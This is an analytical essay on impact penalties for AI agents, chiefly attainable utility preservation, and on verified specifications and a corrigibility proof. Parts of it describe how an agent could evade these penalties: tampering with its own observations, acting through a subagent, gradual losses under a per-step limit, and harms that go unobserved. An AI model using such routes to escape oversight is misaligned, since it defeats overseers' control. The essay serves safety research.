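Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a robot a reward of 1 for each step it spends in a locked storeroom. The reward doesn't depend on the key, but the robot needs the key to open the door. With a discount factor of 0.996, the goal's attainable utility is 249 when the robot is standing at the door with the key, and it falls to zero if the robot drops the key down a drain.

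If we remove the key from the world model, the model records only the robot's position, and its door opens whenever the robot pushes it. The reward function is unchanged, but attainable utility computed in this model is still 249 after the key has gone down the drain.

| | What the reward depends on | What the consequences depend on | Effect of losing the key on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude reward, real world | Position | Position and key | 249 falls to 0 |
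| Crude reward, crude model | Position | Position | None |

In symbols, let s be the full state of the world and φ(s) a crude summary of it. An agent with a crude reward and real dynamics has the Q-value

$$Q_r(s,a) = r(\varphi(s)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_r(s')\right]$$

The full next state s′ still contains everything that could affect later summaries, including the key. In a crude model, the last term is V_r(φ(s′)), so the key is dropped before it can affect the value. SafeLife tested the case where the full state is available, but a variable the model omits falls under the crude-model case.

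Even with real dynamics, the penalty can miss a change to an omitted variable. If an action leaves the agent able to bring about all the same sequences of summaries with the same probabilities, every goal over those summaries keeps its attainable utility, and the penalty is zero. For example, a robot that scratches a painting in the storeroom can still spend as much time there as it likes. A very broad summary may also change too little to matter. One person's death would hardly affect a goal based on a city's total output.

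It isn't clear how far the SafeLife result extends, because nobody has worked out what the learned Q-values responded to. Turner and colleagues called for work on interpreting the Q-values.

### Goals over observations

Turner's 2018 version of AUP seems to avoid the problem of omitted variables entirely, because it has no list of states. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, such as a camera image or a sensor reading. An auxiliary goal is a utility function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a sequence of actions and observations. The agent considers every utility function that a computer program could calculate. For each one, it works out the highest expected utility it could reach over a fixed number of future steps, first if it acts and then waits, and then if it only waits. The penalty is

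$$\sum_{u} 2^{-\ell(u)} \left|Q_u(\text{act, then wait}) - Q_u(\text{wait})\right|$$

where ℓ(u) is the length of the utility function's description in bits. Simpler functions therefore count for more, and a function that takes 20 extra bits to describe has about a millionth of the weight.

Turner claimed that this measure didn't depend on any particular way of describing the world. He acknowledged that no real agent could consider every computable utility function. His first experiments used a much smaller set, in which each goal rewarded one arrangement of a game board. He hoped that a random selection of utility functions would be enough for advanced agents.

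Under the proposal's Theorem 1 ("no free attainable utility"), any action that changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, also changes its ability to achieve some other goal. The reasoning is that an action can improve the agent's prospects only by making some high-scoring observation more likely. Other utility functions also score that observation highly, so the agent's prospects for them change too.

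In the factory example, the theorem means that the penalty for using the well could not be exactly zero if using it improved the controller's prospects for its own goal. But the penalty might come entirely from goals that reward low disposal costs. A harmless new machine that cut costs by the same amount would change the prospects for those goals just as much.

Other researchers objected that the theorem depends on including every computable utility function and can fail for a smaller set, even an infinite one. Suppose an agent's task is to stand in a particular place, and its auxiliary goals differ only in how much they value intact vases compared with intact flowerpots. If all the vases and flowerpots are already broken and can't be repaired, the attainable value of every auxiliary goal stays at zero and the agent never receives a penalty. Critics also thought the theorem showed a bias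 towards inaction more than a way to measure impact. Turner replied that it rules out any complete plan that advances the agent's goal and changes nothing else. He expected something similar to hold for many smaller sets in practice, because so many goals depend on power, but his reasons were informal.

Another objection concerned things the agent can't see. Suppose an agent is playing Go online against a friend of its owner, and it secretly replaces the friend with a computer program while keeping the friend's name on the screen. The agent can no longer win against the friend, but a utility function that depends only on the screen still gives the same score for winning, so that function's attainable utility doesn't fall. Turner answered that this function had never depended on who the opponent was, so there was no inconsistency. His answer defends the definition, but it also means that such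 a goal can't protect anything the observations don't reveal.

Observations can reveal a lot, though, because an agent can often run tests. Suppose the controller can order a laboratory test of the groundwater. One computable utility function gives a score of 1 if the test comes back clean and 0 otherwise. If the controller predicts a 98% chance of a clean result after doing nothing and a 10% chance after using the well, then using the well lowers attainable utility for that function by 0.88, even if nobody listed groundwater as a variable in advance.

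The controller's predictions still have to connect the well with the test result. Turner's formula takes its probabilities from the agent's predictive model. If that model gives a 98% chance of a clean result either way, attainable utility doesn't change. Goals over observations therefore remove the need to choose a list of states, but they still require a predictor that accounts for groundwater. If no test is possible and the contamination never affects anything else the controller observes, it won't change the attainable utility of any purely observational goal, even with a perfect predictor. A utility function could still reward using the well or not using it, but that preference would have nothing to do with groundwater.

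An agent might also tamper with its own observations. Turner's proposal describes a device that would detect which goal the agent was pursuing and show it matching observations. The agent's ability to achieve each goal would then appear unchanged while the agent transformed the world outside. Turner proposed a large penalty for any action that doesn't help with the agent's actual task, such as building the device. Critics doubted that this rule could reliably separate such tricks from ordinary steps in a plan. The rule also wouldn't stop the controller from using the well, which does help with the task.

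### Does impact depend on the state of the world at all?

Turner later argued that impact is a change in agents' ability to get what they want, and that researchers had been wrong to think of it mainly as a change in the state of the world. In his example, receiving a $20,000 bonus feels like a big event whether or not people know what money, or anything else, is made of. Conversely, scrambling stars that nobody can ever reach would be an enormous physical change that doesn't matter to anyone.

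Turner's account is a persuasive explanation of why a broken vase matters to its owner, but it doesn't help the controller detect polluted groundwater. People who don't know about quarks can still tell whether they have received a bonus, because their picture of the world leaves out a level of detail but keeps the fact that matters to them. The factory's model doesn't include whether the groundwater is polluted. The people who drink the water have lost some of their ability to get what they want, as Turner's account says, but the controller's ability, as computed in its own model, is unchanged.

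Turner acknowledged this limit. He wrote that a description of the world can't be as ridiculous as treating everything as a single state, but that any description will do if it can represent what you care about. A description that leaves out something you value fails this condition by definition.

Designers could try to meet the condition by choosing a better description, but that requires some idea of what people care about. In an interview on AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, said an impact measure probably couldn't be both useful and independent of human values. Random goals avoid only part of this problem, because designers don't have to choose the goals but still have to choose which differences between situations those goals can reward.

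### Effects that are too far away

In a more hopeful argument, Wentworth told AXRP that most details about a system are lost in noise before they can affect anything far away, leaving only a few summary facts that do. He expects a wide range of agents to learn to represent those facts. Most things in a large world are far away, so most utility functions depend mainly on the same few facts. Averaging over many utility functions would then tend to pick out those facts, and Wentworth saw this as directly related to AUP.

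If he is right, random goals should be good at registering harm that spreads. Badly polluted groundwater could ruin crops and close businesses for miles around, which would affect many goals. But the argument applies only to goals over the real world, or over a model rich enough to include distant effects. A model that records only output and noise would still omit groundwater, though the argument gives a reason to expect that a capable system learning from broad data would come to represent it. The argument also suggests that, even in a richer model, random goals would miss harms that matter a great deal to a few people nearby but have little effect elsewhere, such as the loss of one family's well.

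Distance is also a practical problem. Turner and colleagues conceded in their SafeLife paper that distant effects may not reach the auxiliary Q-values. If an auxiliary reward depends only on what is close to the agent, and the agent has to travel d steps to reach the damage, the damage can't change any reward for d steps. With discount factor γ, it can change attainable utility by at most a fraction γᵈ of the possible total.

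At 100 steps, this limit is 67% for a discount factor of 0.996 and 5% for 0.97. If a robot moves one metre per step and starts a fire a mile away, the limit is less than 0.2% even at 0.996. The actual change would usually be smaller, because few goals depend entirely on one distant place. Designers would need a discount factor of about 0.9996 to raise the limit to 50% at a mile, which would make the Q-values even slower to learn than in the grid worlds.

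## What can be lost in a complete model while random goals stay achievable?

Even if a model left out no variables, random goals would protect only part of what it described. Most of a random goal's reward would depend on details nobody cares about. Some serious harms don't reduce the agent's future options, and others affect people whose options the penalty doesn't measure. An agent might also get around the penalty by acting through another agent.

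### Air molecules

Krakovna objected that random goals over a detailed description of the real world would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. An agent could then keep nearly all of its attainable utility while destroying things people value.

To see why, suppose the junction has 100 exits instead of three. Closing one exit lowers the average best reward by only 1/10,100, from 100/101 to 99/100. Even when a random goal gives the closed exit the highest reward, the next-best exit is only 1/101 worse on average, whereas someone who cares only about the closed exit loses everything they value.

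With many goals, AUP's scaled penalty for closing the exit is 0.0001, so at λ = 1 the agent would close it for any larger gain in primary reward. Even closing most of the exits incurs only a small penalty.

| Exits closed, out of 100 | Average best reward afterwards | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 0.01 |
| 90 | 0.909 | 0.08 |
| 99 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

Suppose a room contains a vase, and the model records both whether the vase is intact and which of 500,000 arrangements the air is in. An agent that could bring about any arrangement could reach a million states, and breaking the vase would leave it with half of them. The average best reward would fall by about one millionth. If the model recorded only the vase, the average would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

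Raising λ doesn't solve this. If closing a vent rules out 90% of the air arrangements, it would lower the average about nine times as much as breaking the vase. A λ large enough to protect the vase would make the agent far more protective of the vent.

Real robots can't choose where air molecules go. If the air shuffles at random at every step, a goal's expected rewards for an intact vase and for a broken one are both averages over all the arrangements, so both are close to 1/2. With 500,000 arrangements, the typical difference between them is about 700 times smaller than it would be without the air. Raising λ would help, because the air shrinks the difference from every visible change by the same factor. But the agent would have to estimate its Q-values accurately enough to detect such small differences, and a real room has vastly more arrangements.

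Krakovna considered making the agent unable to perceive air molecules, so that its model treated all their arrangements as one state. She pointed out that poisonous gas can be hard to perceive too. Removing detail this way leaves some variables out of the model, and designers would need to know in advance which details were safe to omit.

Filan raised a similar objection with Turner on AXRP, contrasting goals about the positions of molecules with goals about temperature and pressure. Turner answered that auxiliary goals should have the same format as the primary reward, which would probably describe the world in terms of objects. A small calculation supports his answer. Suppose a room has ten objects, including a vase, and each is in one of two conditions. The agent can change these conditions freely, except that it can't repair the vase once it breaks. If every goal gives a separate random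 reward to each of the 1,024 combinations, breaking the vase reduces attainable utility by about 0.1% on average. Suppose instead that every goal rewards one randomly chosen condition of each object, with a random weight between 0 and 1, and adds up these rewards. The best total averages 5. Half of these goals reward an intact vase, with an average weight of 1/2, so breaking it lowers the best total by 1/4 on average, or 5%.

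The penalty is about fifty times larger, although nobody told the agent that vases are better intact. Adding air molecules to the model wouldn't reduce the penalty, because these goals don't depend on them. But someone has to decide what counts as an object.

### When power is a common currency

A more ambitious reply is Turner's idea that power is useful for any goal. This works well for actions that decide whether the agent can act at all. In the room with a million states, an agent that wrecks itself is stuck in one state, so the average best reward falls from almost 1 to 1/2. That drop is about 500,000 times the loss from breaking the vase. Disabling an off-switch is the same change in reverse, so it would incur a heavy penalty even if the random goals were about air molecules.

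The reply is weaker when an agent that already has many options gains more. Going from 100 exits to 1,000 raises the average best reward from 0.990 to 0.999, a gain of less than 1%. A large increase in power would produce a large penalty only if it also let the agent reach good outcomes much sooner, or saved it from losing most of its options.

The reply fails for the vase. Turner asked Krakovna whether her objection would apply if the only auxiliary goal were to stay switched on. She agreed that it wouldn't, since that goal isn't random. But breaking vases doesn't make it harder for a robot to stay switched on, so that goal wouldn't protect them. Turner made a similar distinction on the AXRP podcast, where he said that if designers used AUP on a single, extremely powerful system, the greatest loss would come from the system taking power from people, and broken vases would matter much less.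 Random goals over detailed states may therefore be adequate for the largest dangers but almost useless for the ordinary side effects that AUP prevented in the grid worlds.

### Harms that cost the agent no options

Some harms leave abilities intact because they are soon over. Suppose a hospital robot can earn a little extra primary reward by jolting a stretcher, which causes the patient severe pain for one time step but leaves no injury or memory. The model includes the pain. Afterwards, everything is as it would have been if the robot had done nothing.

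On average, a random goal's reward for the step with the pain differs by 1/3 from its reward for the same step without it. The scaled penalty is therefore below 0.003 at a discount factor of 0.996, as with random rewards on actions. By the reversibility bound, ten steps of pain could change attainable utility by at most 9.8 out of a possible 250.

The designers draw every state's reward independently from the same distribution, so swapping the descriptions of two states doesn't change the expected penalty. The expected penalty depends only on which states can lead to which others, and with what probability. Causing agony for one step therefore gets the same average penalty as switching on a lamp for one step, if the transitions between states are the same in both cases.

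Looking further ahead makes this worse. If the agent measures its abilities only after acting and waiting, and the pain ends during the wait, it finds no difference and the penalty is zero.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a related objection after Turner argued that an impact measure has done its job if people can recover from whatever the agent does. Dai suggested that people might have a goal such as never causing extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. One violation would make that goal permanently unachievable, whatever people could still do afterwards. Turner conceded that AUP does nothing about suffering within the agent's own computations, but he doubted that people's goals are so absolute. If they were, he argued, learning of a single past violation would partly ruin the universe for us forever. His argument is a fair answer to an absolute prohibition, but the patient's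 pain matters even if people can tolerate some pain in the world.

Turner also expected people's reactions to provide some protection. If jolting the stretcher created a 10% chance that the staff would switch the robot off for good, the attainable value of a goal worth 250 would fall to about 225, and the penalty would be substantial. But this protection depends on the staff noticing. Turner acknowledged in 2018 that an AUP agent might still do small bad things if it was practically sure nobody would find out.

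A promise can be even harder to protect. Suppose a robot has promised to visit a lonely resident at noon, and from then on the model permanently records whether it kept its word. Doing nothing breaks the promise but always has zero penalty. Keeping the promise leads to a different permanent record. If nothing else varies, a random goal's rewards for the two records average 1/2 each and differ by 1/3 on average, so the scaled penalty for keeping the promise is about 2/3. Lost trust wouldn't correct this. If breaking the promise made people less willing to help the robot, keeping it would leave the robot with more options than doing nothing would, and AUP would penalize that gain too.

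### Whose options?

Filan worried about whose abilities AUP measures. This worry applies even to a complete model, because a person can lose options while the robot keeps all of its own. On AXRP, Turner accepted that his answer relies on people being able to correct the robot. Otherwise, he said, it would "keep doing an imperfect thing forever", or a modest version of it. He didn't think AUP would prevent an agent from manipulating people unless the manipulation was a way to gain power.

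Even a fully correctable robot serves only the people who can give it instructions. If a delivery robot blocks a stranger's wheelchair ramp, the robot's owner can tell it to move, but the stranger can't.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, propose measuring the effect on others directly. Their agent has a probability distribution over value functions, which give the total reward that others can expect from each state. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives an extra reward:

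$$\gamma\,\alpha \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

Here P(V) is the probability of each value function V, and α sets how much the agent cares about others. The value functions can belong to agents with different bodies and skills, whereas AUP always calculates its Q-values as if the robot itself will pursue the goal.

In a grid world used to test this, two agents each have to build a box in a locked factory, and there is only one key. An agent that finishes can leave the key for the other or walk out with it, which makes the other's task impossible. When the first agent optimized only its own reward, it took the key. In a version where both agents worked at the same time, returning the key lowered the first agent's reward by 1 and raised the second agent's by 90.

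| Weight on the second agent's reward | First agent's total | Second agent's total | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90: keeps the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1: returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1: lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

AUP would give the first agent no reason to return the key. Walking out with it doesn't reduce the agent's own abilities, and a penalty can only discourage actions, so it can't motivate the agent to take an extra step for someone else's benefit.

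Another example in *Be Considerate* involves a harm that doesn't reduce anyone's options. One agent owns a garden on the shortest path to the exit and loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. The acting agent walks through the garden if it gives the owner no weight, and around it at a weight of 1. Because value functions include how others feel about what happens as well as what they can do, this method could also count the pain of the patient on the stretcher. But giving one person a lot of weight can lead the agent to harm another. At a weight of 10, the acting agent loses 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer route.

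Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried a version that counts losses to others but gives no credit for gains. When the agents took turns playing with a doll, this version left the doll where it was because moving it would have harmed one of them, while the basic version moved it closer to most of the agents.

This method needs information that AUP was designed to do without. The researchers didn't address how to obtain a realistic distribution over value functions. They warn that with a wrong one, designers may believe a policy protects people when it doesn't. Different people's rewards may also be on different scales, with no obvious way to compare them. In some cases, the agent would have an incentive never to finish its task, to avoid being penalized for the harm it had done.

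A compromise would be to draw random goals but measure how well people, rather than the robot, could achieve them. Designers would then need a model of what people can do, but not of what they want. This should protect access to the key, since the second agent needs it for any goal that involves the factory. It wouldn't protect the garden, because trespassing doesn't reduce what the owner can do. It would also be difficult in practice, since a person's possible actions are hard to write down.

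### Acting through another agent

In *Subagents and impact measures*, Stuart Armstrong examines how an agent could use another agent to get around a penalty. AUP measures what the original agent can do, so if a second agent acts on its behalf, the original agent's measured abilities may change very little even though the two together have a large effect on the world.

Turner had expected AUP to cover this case. In 2018, he argued that an agent creating a powerful successor would count as roughly the same impact as the agent becoming equally powerful itself, because it could use the successor to achieve its auxiliary goals. Armstrong replied that an agent's measured abilities also depend on any restrictions it places on its future actions, so the measure fails if the agent can choose those restrictions. Turner basically agreed.

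Drawing more random goals doesn't help, because AUP measures all of them through the same agent's actions. In 2020, Turner proposed a version for very capable systems that drops the auxiliary goals and penalizes the agent for becoming better at its primary goal. He thought this would close other loopholes, but Armstrong's objection still applied. Turner took this as some evidence that the problem was harder than earlier ones, though he still expected a better design to solve it. The change would also remove the protection for vases, since breaking one may not affect how well a robot can achieve its primary goal. In 2021, he told AXRP that he was leaning toward the view that there is no clean way to stop a utility-maximizing agent from taking power.

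### Can a measure be value-free, safe and useful?

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper on power-seeking, argued that it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. Achieving any two of these is easier. For example, suppose an agent can earn a reward of at most 1 from its task and receives a penalty of 2 for any action. This penalty requires no knowledge of human values and prevents the agent from causing any catastrophe, but the agent never does anything.

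*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) gives an example of the conflict. A robot's fastest route runs through a shallow pool, and on the way it would kick a bucket of water into the pool. The bucket might contain ordinary water, water with a carefully balanced salt content for an industrial process, or water from the last bath someone's husband took before he died. The robot can refill the bucket from the pool, which undoes the kick if people care only about the quantity of water, but not if they care about the exact molecules.

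Turner replied that the robot could walk around the bucket. Armstrong answered that nearly every action is irreversible according to some utility function, so an agent that avoided all such actions would do nothing. Sometimes an irreversible action, such as kicking the bucket, is the right one.

Michael Cohen, another participant in the discussion, suggested that random goals could distinguish some of these cases without any information about human preferences. If the salt mixture is hard to recreate, losing it makes goals that need it harder to achieve by roughly the effort of replacing it, so the penalty is higher than for losing ordinary water. This repeats the argument from shared resources, and it is plausible for the industrial mixture. But the bath water would be easy to replace with something equally useful, and its value to the widow has nothing to do with its usefulness. A complete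 model might record her grief, but under random goals it would count like any other difference between states.

In a different reply to Armstrong, Krakovna said that designers can lower λ when the task is urgent, for example if the robot has to put out a fire on the other side of the pool. They can also give more weight to auxiliary goals that matter to people. These adjustments would work, but designers can make them only if they know something about what the bucket is worth. Armstrong concluded that a measure of low impact needs some human preferences but not all of them, since people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact.

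The argument shows only that value-free measures can't distinguish two actions that have the same effect on the agent's options and differ only in how much people mind. Turner argues that real catastrophes usually do have a distinctive effect on options. Shah had asked what would happen if people cared above all about being better than machines at games, so that a program winning at Go would be a catastrophe. Turner answered that people could switch the program off and be the best again, whereas a true catastrophe destroys their ability to achieve many different goals. Turner's answer is more convincing for an AI system that takes over a country than for the bath water.

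Usefulness also affects safety in practice. Turner told AXRP that if companies could reliably limit their systems' impact, competition would push them to raise the limit a little further, and he expected some to raise it too far. That pressure would be stronger if a measure prevented catastrophes only at settings where the agent did little useful work.

Krakovna shared Shah's doubts about value-free measures, but didn't think it mattered much whether a measure was value-free. She told AXRP that designers could include human preferences in how they describe the world, in the weights on different options, or both. She was unsure whether this would be easier than teaching an agent human values in general, but she said a separate low-impact term might make the whole reward easier for people to interpret.

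An informative goal can protect more than a random one. A goal that gives a reward of 1 for an intact vase and 0 for a broken one loses all of its attainable utility when the vase breaks, however many air molecules the model contains. But designers would have to think of the vase first, and AUP was meant to protect things they hadn't thought of. In 2018, Turner gave another reason for caution in a list of requirements for impact measures that he later stopped endorsing. People need an impact measure mainly because the attempt to teach the agent their values may fail, and a measure that relies on the same knowledge of those values can fail along with it.

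An agent could get informative goals without designers listing them by inferring preferences from the state in which it finds the world, an approach Krakovna mentioned in her reply to Armstrong. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have taken care not to knock it over. The method should work best for things that people have visibly made an effort to preserve. Clean groundwater under a factory may have stayed clean without anyone's effort, so the agent could infer much less from it about whether anyone cares.

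## What would the penalty add to a verified specification?

A verified AUP requirement would guarantee that, in the world model, none of the agent's actions changes its ability to achieve the chosen auxiliary goals by more than a stated amount. This could catch some harms that the rest of the specification leaves out. It wouldn't cover variables missing from the world model, so protection for those has to come from people, a larger model or measurements of the real world.

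### A limit on change

With the AUP reward, an agent can accept a large change in its abilities if the task reward is large enough. A verified specification would more naturally set a fixed limit on that change. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing them. A limit on change qualifies because an agent can always satisfy it by doing nothing.

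Let ε be the limit. The certificate would cover every modeled state x that the agent can reach, every action a that it might take there, and every auxiliary goal r_i on a fixed list:

$$\left|Q_{r_i}(x,a) - Q_{r_i}(x,\varnothing)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

In the factory example, the controller could run a loud process to treat its waste water, or pump the water down a disused well and contaminate groundwater that the model omits. Treating the water changes each of the two auxiliary goals' Q-values by 0.2, and using the well changes neither. With ε at 0.1, a verifier would reject a controller that treats the water and certify one that uses the well every day, and both results would be correct for the model.

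A limit on each step also allows gradual losses. Suppose an agent can permanently give up 1 of its 250 units of attainable utility at every step. If the limit ε is 1, every step stays within it, and after 250 steps the agent has no attainable utility left. Designers could also limit the total change relative to a world in which the agent never acted. But an agent that had rescued a vase might then have to throw it away to stay within that limit.

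The certificate covers only the goals on the list, so a random list covers the true reward only by chance. A verifier could instead use the reversibility bound, which holds for every goal over the model's states. It would have to prove that the agent could get from the state after its action to the state after waiting, and back, within k steps. That guarantee would be stronger than one for 30 random goals, but it would rule out every irreversible step, including harmless ones such as using up a battery. Random goals are more useful when the agent's job requires some irreversible steps and designers want to allow only the small ones.

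### What the certificate leaves open

Leaving variables out of a model tends to make this certificate easier to obtain. If the omitted variables don't affect the modeled ones, every goal over the smaller model is also a goal over the larger one, with the same attainable utility. A limit that holds for all goals in the larger model therefore also holds in the smaller one. If the model has only one state, every action passes. The rule that a model must cover every effect relevant to the specification doesn't prevent this, because a limit on modeled change doesn't make any unmodeled effect relevant.

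Dalrymple and colleagues show how to discount a guarantee when the model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most q at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-q)^n$$

over n steps. With q at 0.001, this is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. For the factory, though, q could be zero. The model predicts output and noise perfectly, so the certified limit on change really does hold at every step, while the groundwater gets worse.

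The paper also answers the objection that the world may be too complex for any model to be accurate enough. One reply is that a model can represent its own uncertainty. Another is that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be too. This second reply doesn't help with the groundwater, because a controller can reliably pump waste down a well without representing where the waste goes.

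Their last reply is more persuasive. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people check them. A hydrologist who read the factory model's list of variables could notice that groundwater was missing. She would find it much harder to spot the same gap in a neural network.

Uncertainty about human behaviour can make a limit on change impossible to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and easy to interpret, so they suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. One possible behaviour is that the staff switch a robot off if it moves and leave it on if it waits. The robot would then lose all its attainable utility by moving, so the verifier could certify only a robot that stays still. To allow useful work,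 the modelers would have to rule that behaviour out or give it a low probability.

### What the proof would cost

AUP requires the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal. The standard method starts with a guess for every state and improves all the guesses in repeated sweeps, each of which multiplies the largest error by the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.996, reducing an error of 250 to 0.1 takes about 2,000 sweeps, so 30 goals take about 60,000. A model with 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states to update in each sweep, and each additional variable doubles that number.

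Checking an answer is cheaper than finding one. Suppose that someone supplies a bounded function W that satisfies the following inequality for every modeled state x and action a:

$$W(x) \ge r(x) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, W(x')$$

Then no policy can earn more than W(x) from state x, because applying the inequality at every step adds up all the rewards the policy could collect. The verifier can check the inequality in one pass through the model. To get a lower limit, it can calculate what any single policy earns. To certify that an action causes no large loss, the verifier compares an upper limit on what the agent could achieve after waiting with a lower limit on what it can still achieve after acting. To rule out a large gain, it uses a lower limit for waiting and an upper limit for acting.

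An untrusted AI system could search for W and for good policies, since a wrong answer would fail the check. A large model has too many states to check one by one, so the proof would have to cover whole groups of states at once. When no exact proof is feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification.

### The research programme in 2026

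The largest effort to build such tools is probably Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. Its aims have changed since it began.

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped a competition to fund a specialized machine-learning team. He had expected the team to develop AI systems that could use the programme's modeling and proof tools. But general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he now thought they would gain many of these skills without the team's work.

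*Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann's revised thesis as programme director, reports that £18 million moved from this work to the tools themselves. The original plan was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann thinks timely international agreement is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for systems such as power grids and water supplies.

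One of Ammann's examples of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to doing nothing. It uses the same kind of baseline as AUP, but someone has to define the harm. Defining it is easier for a firewall than for a household robot, because engineers can write down much of what the software should and shouldn't do. Even so, the model can leave out something important. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

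As AI systems do more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds tools to help people find hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. Such tools could prompt someone to ask where the well leads, which an AUP certificate would not.

### A penalty on beliefs

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes an AUP-style penalty in a proof for settings where the agent can't see the whole state and instead has a belief, which gives a probability to each possible state.

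The basic version is a one-round game. An assistant makes an observation and sends a message to a human. It can then wait for approval, shut itself down, or act without approval, which disables its off-switch. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

Let b be the assistant's belief before the move and b′ its predicted belief afterwards. The designers choose k auxiliary utilities, each of which gives every state x a number u_i(x) between 0 and 1. The penalty is

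$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\sum_x b(x)\,u_i(x) - \sum_x b'(x)\,u_i(x)\right|$$

This formula compares expected utilities, whereas AUP compares attainable ones. The formula doesn't account for what the assistant could do next, so it can miss a lost ability and penalize a trivial movement. Suppose the only auxiliary utility is 1 when a robot is in a storeroom and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.996, the two penalties measure the following changes.

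| Action | Change in expected utility | Change in attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Standing outside, drop the only key down a drain | None | 249 falls to 0 |
| Step out of the room with the key in hand | 1 falls to 0 | 250 falls to 249 |

Designers can get around this by defining a utility in terms of an ability. Nayebi does so for the off-switch, with a utility that is 1 in states where the switch would work and 0 elsewhere. In principle, a utility could also be the attainable utility of a random goal, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. That would bring the penalty much closer to AUP, but it would also bring back the extra compute needed to calculate attainable utility. Without that calculation, Nayebi's penalty takes little compute, and he suggests that a language model could compute a version of it in a single pass.

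Nayebi also uses a different baseline from the original AUP, assuming that the no-op leaves the world unchanged, so the penalty compares the present with the future. If a train pulls into a station while a robot waits, any utility that depends on the train changes and the robot is penalized. In the original AUP, the train would also arrive after the no-op, so waiting would have no penalty.

### What the theorem proves

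Nayebi's assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities, with weights α₁ to α₅ in decreasing order. They reward it for waiting for approval, keeping the off-switch usable, sending only true messages, having a low impact and doing its task. The task utility lies between −B and B. Let c be the smallest penalty above zero that can occur. The theorem assumes that

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5$$

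These conditions stop a large task reward from outweighing the safety terms. For example, if B is 1 and c is 0.01, the weights could be 304, 203, 202, 201 and 1. A smaller c requires larger gaps.

By the theorem, the best policy always waits for approval, never interferes with the switch, never lies and has a low-impact penalty of zero. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can. The proof replaces each bad choice with a better one and shows that the weighted sum goes up. For example, replacing an unapproved action with waiting gains at least 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ each time, which is positive by the first condition.

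By the time the low-impact penalty enters the proof, the assistant already waits for approval and tells the truth, so the penalty only helps choose which true message to send. The proof also assumes that some true message brings the penalty to exactly zero. This is a strong assumption, because an approved action that moves a box will usually change any utility that depends on the box, whatever the message said.

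A second result covers many rounds and imperfectly learned utilities. It limits the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or has a nonzero impact penalty. But the safety margins must exceed everything the assistant might gain in later rounds. Nayebi calculates that larger weights can make all the margins big enough only if the discount factor is below 1/3. At 1/3, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a fifty-thousandth of its value, so slow harms would hardly affect the assistant's choices. For higher discount factors, such as the 0.996 used in the AUP grid-world experiments, he proposes capping the rewards.

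Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break these rules. To check a limited number of steps, he proposes running the agent repeatedly in a simulator. The test in his proof classifies an agent as safe if the estimated frequency of violations is below 1/4, so an agent that broke the rules in 1% of runs would normally pass. Ruling out a frequency above 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a violation, and the result would hold only for the simulated world.

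### Uncertainty is different from omission

Using the controller's beliefs solves part of the problem, because the penalty can then register likely damage that nobody has observed. Suppose the factory's model includes groundwater but the controller has no way to test it. The controller might be 95% sure the water is clean before it uses the well and 20% sure afterwards. An auxiliary utility that is 1 for clean water and 0 for contaminated water then falls by 0.75. A random utility changes by a third as much on average, or 0.25.

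If groundwater isn't in the model, the only relevant state is "quiet factory". Its probability is 1 both before and after the controller uses the well, so the penalty is zero. Probabilities over a fixed list of states must add up to 1, so a state that isn't on the list gets none. Designers could add a state called "something else has gone wrong", but the model would still need a basis for assigning it a higher probability after the well is used.

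The other safety terms have the same gap. Nayebi defines a true message in a formal language that describes the model's states and the assistant's observations. That language has no sentence for "This will contaminate the groundwater." The controller could therefore ask permission to use the well, truthfully report that the factory will stay quiet, and leave its off-switch alone. It would satisfy all four safety terms, and only the human could prevent the harm.

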